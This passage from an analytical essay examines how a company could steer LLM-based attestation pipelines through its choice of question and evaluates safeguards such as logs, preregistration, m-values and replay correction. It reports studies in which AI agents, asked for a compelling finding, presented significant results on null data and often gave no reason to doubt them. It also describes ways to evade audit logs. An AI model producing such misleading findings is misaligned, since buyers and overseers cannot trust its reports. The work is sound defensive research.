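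Other maps have wider extremes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers 2,430 ways to test whether models are prone to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand influences an estimate. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could argue that models resist anchoring, or that they are as prone to it as humans, by choosing which part of the map to report. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) warns that a very small number of decisions can dramatically change how well simulated respondents match real ones. The first study in the published version compares 252 configurations. All of these maps include both choices that a fixed pipeline locks and choices that it leaves open, so the company could not reach every point on them.

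### What limits the search

Cost does little to stop a sender from trying many questions. Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a project with 145,277 texts and several prompts for each task. A search over one yes/no question costs far less. Even at the audit prototype's rate on Amazon's enclaves, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, asking twenty questions about 20,000 tokens of test reports would cost about $23.

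The published question also has to look reasonable, which rules out "Explain why the heater is safe" but leaves many other wordings. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers have little guidance on how to design prompts, and that comparing a few variations can identify only the best of those few. Without an agreed standard, a buyer has no basis for asking why the company chose one ordinary wording over another. The company can also have a model write the wordings. Baumann and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write 72 of their 199 prompts as paraphrases, which they then checked by hand.

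Stricter standards for what counts as reasonable help partially. Restricting the choice to strong models cut the feasibility of false positives from 94% to 70%, and in the study by Bertran and colleagues, rejecting unsound analyses had a similar effect.

A record of the company's questions could be a much stronger limit, depending on what it shows. When errors are independent, buyers who learn only that the company always asks ten questions have their confidence in a published "safe" fall to 40%, but buyers who see all ten answers benefit from the extra questions. An unsafe heater would be called "safe" ten times in a row only once in ten billion tries, so ten answers of "safe" would nearly prove that the heater is safe.

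The number of questions a sender tries can also be informative. In the example, a company with a safe heater gets "safe" on its first try and has no reason to continue. If companies stop as soon as they get the answer they want, a record of seven tries shows that the first six answers were "unsafe". Real pipelines sometimes reject safe heaters too, so an honest company might also try again, but many tries would still suggest that the heater is unsafe.

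Trying many questions gains the company less when they produce errors on the same cases, and this is the limit it can do least about. Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that errors cluster strongly. The seven strongest models had an average false-positive rate of about 27%, and using at least five prompts with each gave some 35 set-ups per task. If the errors had been independent, every hypothesis would almost certainly have had a false positive from at least one set-up, but 30% had none. GPT-4o's errors cannot have been independent across prompts either, because five independent prompts would have produced a false positive for 78% of hypotheses, more than the 70% for which any set-up produced one. The wrong answers in FramingQA also clustered in particular cases.

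Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer an explanation for some of this clustering. They had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers label texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that the students also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions made people agree more with one another and with the models.

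Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two results are compatible because Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks, after removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, while Nakamura and colleagues compared individual texts and kept the ambiguous ones. The Nakamura study also mainly compared different models, so it is only indirect evidence about different wordings on one model.

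If ambiguity has the same effect on wordings, both single rewordings and extra tries would help a company most when its test reports are borderline, particularly if nobody had defined "safe". A company with borderline reports also has more reason to try many wordings than one whose heater passed easily, so a buyer can't assume that published answers come from a typical mix of heaters.

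## Which safeguards limit control through the question

The heater company can slant its question, try many questions in private, ask an AI agent for an impressive result, or ask about something its heater happens to do well. No single safeguard prevents all of these, and a company that knows which safeguard it faces can sometimes get around it.

### Showing the question

If the attestation covers the question, the company can't mislead buyers about what it asked. But buyers also have to judge how much the question influences the answer, and a request that looks harmless can have a very large effect.

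Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme that had no effect. They told AI agents to explore the data, provide "one compelling, defensible finding", explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. A test chosen in advance would come out significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Depending on the agent, 31–85% of these reports gave no concrete reason in their opening to doubt the finding.

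The heater company could make the same request about its warranty records, and most buyers would see nothing wrong with it. Expertise may not help much either, because trained reviewers passed most of the opposed analyses in the persona experiments. A regulator or a large retailer could do better by asking the pipeline the company's question about heaters already known to be safe or unsafe. The answers would give estimates of *a* and *b*, the two numbers a buyer needs to correct for the tilt.

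### Logging every question

A log of every run exposes questions the company asked but did not publish. *Attestable Audits* and similar designs sign one run at a time, so a sender can make several runs and show only the best. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a separate service record every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The sealed record shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept.

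Conversations with a chatbot are harder to log, because users edit earlier questions, regenerate answers and delete whole conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that handles these changes. Each question and answer carries a hash of the previous one, and an edit or a regenerated answer starts a new branch without overwriting the old one. The system combines the hashes of all branches and conversations into one fingerprint for the whole account, which the user and the server both sign. If the user deletes a conversation, a marker replaces it and still commits to its contents. The overhead was small in a prototype, where the cryptographic steps took a few milliseconds at most and added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

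However, *VCT* also lets users share only part of their history. The recipient can check that nobody has altered that part, but this doesn't show what the user left out. Heater buyers would therefore have to insist on the whole record. Even then, the company could keep questions out of its record by using a second account or having a supplier ask them. A log for each product would be better than one for each account. The independent body that loads the heater's test reports could have the pipeline record every question about that heater, whoever asks it.

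Even this log would miss questions put to another copy of the model. The company has its own test reports, and if the pipeline runs a model that anyone can rent or download, the company can build a private replica. It can then try twenty questions on the replica and put only the best one to the real pipeline, in which case the log would accurately show a single question.

Bicakci's system for grant applications keeps the model confidential, partly to reduce this kind of gaming. That would prevent a company from rehearsing its question on the exact model, but it would also prevent buyers from testing the question unless the operator gave them access.

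Without a log, a receiver can ask the sender about unreported tries or assume a number of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting tests of AI models, asks whether the tester ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model and left out the results, but a dishonest sender can say no. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates whether a published lead would still be convincing if the company behind the model had made a given number of hidden tries. If a lead fails this test, luck and selection could explain it, but that doesn't show that anybody cheated. In the earlier example with independent errors, a signed "safe" passed this kind of test for up to five tries. But buyers know neither the number of tries nor how much the errors overlap.

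### Committing to a question in advance

A *committed question* is a question the sender fixes and publishes before anyone can know its answer. How well it limits the sender's control depends on what the sender can't yet test it on.

Hall's proposal for prediction markets, published by a16z crypto, locks the model and the prompt together, so the creator of a contract can test prompts on that model but not on future news. Heater buyers would get similar protection only if the company committed to the model and prompt before the laboratory ran its tests. Even then, the company could still test prompts on reports from its own workshop.

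Thomas and colleagues suggest committing to the prompts and analysis before the model exists. A researcher finalizes both on current models and registers them publicly, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can still rehearse on the data, but not on the model used for the final result.

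They tested this protocol on the peer-review and food-diary tasks from the last section. Whenever one of the 11 configurations produced the false effect with one of the 20 models (a "hack"), they checked whether it also did so with the next model released. On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed to carry over, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries.

They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. Two diary prompts that had not hacked GPT-5.4 worked on Grok 4.20, but a researcher who had already committed to a different prompt could not have switched to one of them.

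On the diaries, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but 24% of all results counted as hacks, so a rehearsed configuration did hardly better than an arbitrary one. This is partly because many of the diary hacks were probably luck. On the reviews, 26% of hacks carried over, while 12% of all results counted as hacks, so rehearsal roughly doubled the chance of success. These comparisons give a rough idea of how much the heater company would gain by rehearsing on a model other than the one in the pipeline.

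There is less evidence about wording than the totals suggest. Five of the 11 configurations changed the sampling settings, presented ten items at once, or did both, and these five produced five of the seven hacks in the preregistered test. A sixth came from the plain baseline prompt, so only one came from a slanted prompt. The full set of review results is more informative about wording, because ten of its 23 hacks came from changes to the prompt's text. Eight of those ten failed on the next model.

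Thomas and colleagues also considered a strategic researcher who registers either the configuration that worked best on the latest model or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least 50% when they analyzed each provider's models separately, though some of those groups were small. When they built a true effect into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on resampled data. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

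A sender could also register many questions in secret and reveal only the one that worked. If each had an independent 26% chance of carrying over, five secret registrations would give a 78% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that another, OSF, makes registrations public after a delay. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, penalizes extra attempts. Every audit that someone starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it. For example, if the heater company had a total allowance of 5% and wanted five attempts, each could have at most a 1% chance of a false pass.

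The main drawback of waiting for the next model is that the pipeline is no longer fixed. Buyers trusted the system partly because an independent body had examined the model, and nobody can examine a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues recommend setting conditions in advance, such as a minimum benchmark score and a maximum rate of invalid answers. An attestation could still prove which model gave the final answer. As a compromise, the independent body could replace the model on a regular schedule and accept questions only before each replacement.

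### Comparing a report with others that could have appeared

When an agent analyses data, the receiver can ask whether its conclusion is typical of the conclusions that reasonable analyses would reach. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this called the *m-value*, short for "multiverse value". A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another reasonable analysis would produce one. For a reported result *t*, it is

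*m* = 2 × min{share of analyses with results ≤ *t*, share with results ≥ *t*}

If only 2% of reasonable analyses gave a result as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04.

Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral personas, record every analysis the agents try, and drop those that fail a review by another AI model. The remaining analyses form the reference set. For the question of whether immigration reduces support for welfare, the procedure left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100.

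Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this set. If the human analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They interpret this as substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess could have a different cause, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The choice of agent made little difference, since using a reference set built with Codex instead of Claude Code led to the same classification for 93% of the human reports.

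A low m-value is a useful warning, but a sender can easily avoid one. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the reference set had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, and anything beyond about ±2 counts as significant. A sender could therefore report a strong negative effect or a significant positive one without triggering the warning. The range would be more useful to a buyer than the m-value, because it shows that the same data can support opposite conclusions.

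The m-value also depends on who builds the reference set. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make extreme negative results look ordinary. The heater company should therefore have no say in the choice of personas.

Personas may also have stopped working on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result as Miao and colleagues, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents finding significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents finding significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. This partly reassures buyers whose pipeline runs a recent model, but the same GPT-6-Luna agents found a "compelling" effect in 98% of datasets with no effects.

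### Replaying the agent's choices

Gunsilius and colleagues propose correcting the p-value for the agent's search. If the pipeline tries several analyses of the warranty records and reports the one in which the new heater looks best, the p-value is too low, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how the agent chose. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so researchers can measure how it tends to choose by running it repeatedly.

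The method draws many smaller random samples from the original data and runs the reported analysis on each. It sorts them into favourable samples, where the p-value is at least as low as the one reported, and all the others. A fresh agent with the original prompt then analyses samples from both groups. If the agent chooses the reported analysis more often on favourable samples, its choice depended on the results. The corrected p-value is

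*u r*₁ / [*u r*₁ + (1 − *u*) *r*₀]

where *u* is the reported p-value, *r*₁ is how often fresh agents choose the same analysis on favourable samples, and *r*₀ is how often they choose it on the others. If the two rates are equal, the p-value stays as it was.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to a well-known 1994 study of how a higher minimum wage affected fast-food employment. GPT-6-Luna reported a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.025. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the p-value could be as high as 0.052, so their test no longer counts the result as significant.

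The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant before and after the correction. In the real studies, Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment or invented one, so it could not have any effect. The third column shows how often a test chosen in advance would detect the true effect.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | Test chosen in advance | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effects | 98.0% | – | 5.1% |
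| Three real studies, no effect | 97.1% | – | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 78.8% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 99.0% | 87.9% |

The correction removes nearly all the false findings but also misses about half of the smaller true effects. It needs a lot of computing, with 640 replays for each analysis in the top row and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no fresh agent chose the original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a corrected value. It also assumes that agents describe their own analyses accurately.

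Letting the agent correct its own results for multiple testing works less well. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied a standard adjustment that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On other samples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, so the size of the adjustment depended on how it happened to search. In the simulated trials, the agents never gave an adjusted p-value as their main result.

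Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher chose the prompt without looking at the data, so their method does not correct for the sender's choice of question. The heater company could search the warranty records itself, find the most flattering analysis and describe it exactly in the question. Every fresh agent would then run that analysis whatever the sample showed, so the two rates would be equal and the method would leave the misleading p-value unchanged. Only a log or a commitment made before the company had the records could reveal or prevent this search.

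### Asking in several ways

A yes/no verdict on the test reports has no p-value to correct, so the operator can instead have the pipeline answer several versions of the company's question and publish the combined result. This makes it harder for the company to benefit from one lucky wording.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. For each wording of an instruction, the researchers generated five more with the same meaning and averaged the scores. This reduced contradictory scores and errors in every model tested. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases also worked well and needed no extra queries afterwards.

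The new wordings all start from the original one, though, so they are likely to share any slant it has. Suppose the pipeline gives the heater a safety score, and its score for wording *i* is

*sᵢ* = *t* + *c* + *eᵢ*

where *t* is the score the evidence supports, *c* is a slant that all the wordings share, and *eᵢ* is the quirk of one wording. If the quirks are independent, averaging over *n* wordings shrinks their typical effect by a factor of √*n*, but *c* stays the same size. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) draws the same distinction between general sensitivity to prompts, which makes answers inconsistent, and framing, which pushes them in a particular direction. It reports such directional errors even in simple numerical comparisons, where the right answer is "more", "less" or "equal".

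Taking a majority vote across wordings of a question can make a shared slant worse. If each wording independently has a 60% chance of getting a wrong "safe", the majority of 21 wordings will be wrong about 83% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 17% of the time. A vote therefore helps only when most of the wordings work. That is probably true of the neutral templates that Hua and colleagues tested, but a company with an interest in the answer would try to supply mostly misleading wordings.

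The operator can ask both "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" and publish "no clear verdict" if the answers contradict each other. The company then can't benefit from the model's preference for saying "yes" or "no". Swapping the order of the options guards against a preference for the first or last position, which is why Thomas and colleagues showed the two diary days in random order. But swapping the order is not enough by itself, because most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in Huang's tests came from the words "yes" and "no".

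Neither method removes the effect of a claim that appears in both questions. Suppose, in Huang's formula with *m* and *s* both set to 0.2 as before, that the test reports lead the model to lean slightly against the heater (θ = −0.2). Its probability of answering that the heater is safe, averaged over the two opposite questions, is then 31%. If the company adds "According to the verified test report, no unit overheated" to both questions, and this raises θ to 0.2, the average rises to 69%. To counter this, the operator would have to remove the sentence or ask for the report.

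Giving the model the missing information seems to work better than telling it to be careful. In their study of gain and loss wordings, Zhang and colleagues also told models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them. This reduced the disagreement between the two wordings, but by less than stating both probabilities did.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has a model consider the opposite framing of a question, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. Lim, Kim and Whang tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether men are more rational or women more emotional. On one benchmark, the models' bias was on average twice as large when the question was negative as when it was positive. Existing methods for reducing bias lowered average bias but often left this gap in place and sometimes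 widened it, whereas *DeFrame* cut it by 92%.

That result may not carry over to the heater. The method also cut the bias by 93%, so little bias was left to differ between framings. The right answer to these questions was always "unknown", so a model could remove both the bias and the gap between framings by becoming more cautious. A pipeline that answered "unknown" about every heater would be consistent too, but it wouldn't help buyers.

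### Letting an opponent ask too

A competitor or a consumer group could write a second question, and buyers could see both answers. No published study seems to have tested this with language models, but the theory described earlier gives some reason to expect it to work.

Suppose a competitor asks a question that leans towards "unsafe" as strongly as the company's leading question leans towards "safe". The AI then answers "safe" for 65% of safe heaters and 2% of unsafe ones, and any heater that passes the competitor's question also passes the company's. If both answers are "safe", buyers who were 30% confident that a heater is safe can be 93% confident. If the answers differ, buyers stay at 30%, because the answers differ for 33% of safe heaters and 33% of unsafe ones. Buyers who approve a heater only when both answers are "safe" are right 88% of the time, compared with 75% when they see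 only the answer to the company's leading question.

Because of the competitor's question, the company now does best by replacing its leading question with the neutral one. Buyers can then be 57% confident in a heater that passes the neutral question and fails the competitor's, so they approve it. The approval rate rises from 21% to 34%, and buyers are right 90% of the time.

This depends on buyers knowing how much each question favours one side. It also assumes that the competitor's interests oppose the company's, which might not be true if both sell heaters with the same fault. If both sides can try many questions in private, each will usually find a favourable answer in a close case. Buyers would then see two conflicting answers, from which they could at least infer that the case is close.

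### Choosing the topic

All of these safeguards apply only after somebody has chosen a question. Suppose the heater never overheats but its power cord wears through after a year. The company can choose "Does the heater overheat?", commit to it before the laboratory starts work, log it as the only question it asked, and have the pipeline answer twenty paraphrases and their opposites. Every answer will correctly indicate that the heater doesn't overheat, and the certificate will include nothing about the cord.

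Asking the question several ways can't help, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. The replay correction and the m-value don't help either, because they measure how the pipeline or other analysts would handle the question as asked. A log reveals the omission only if the company asked about the cord first, which a careful company would avoid. A commitment helps if the company doesn't know its heater's weak points when it commits, but its engineers probably do.

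An opponent that knew of the problem could ask about the cord. Buyers could also treat silence about a common hazard as bad news, as in the unravelling argument, but only if they knew which hazards to expect.

The more reliable remedy is to take the choice of topic away from the company. A regulator could publish a standard list of questions on topics such as overheating, wiring and tipping over, and have the pipeline answer all of them for every heater. Buyers would then depend on whoever writes the list, and manufacturers would have good reason to lobby over its contents. A new kind of heater might also have a fault that the list doesn't cover.
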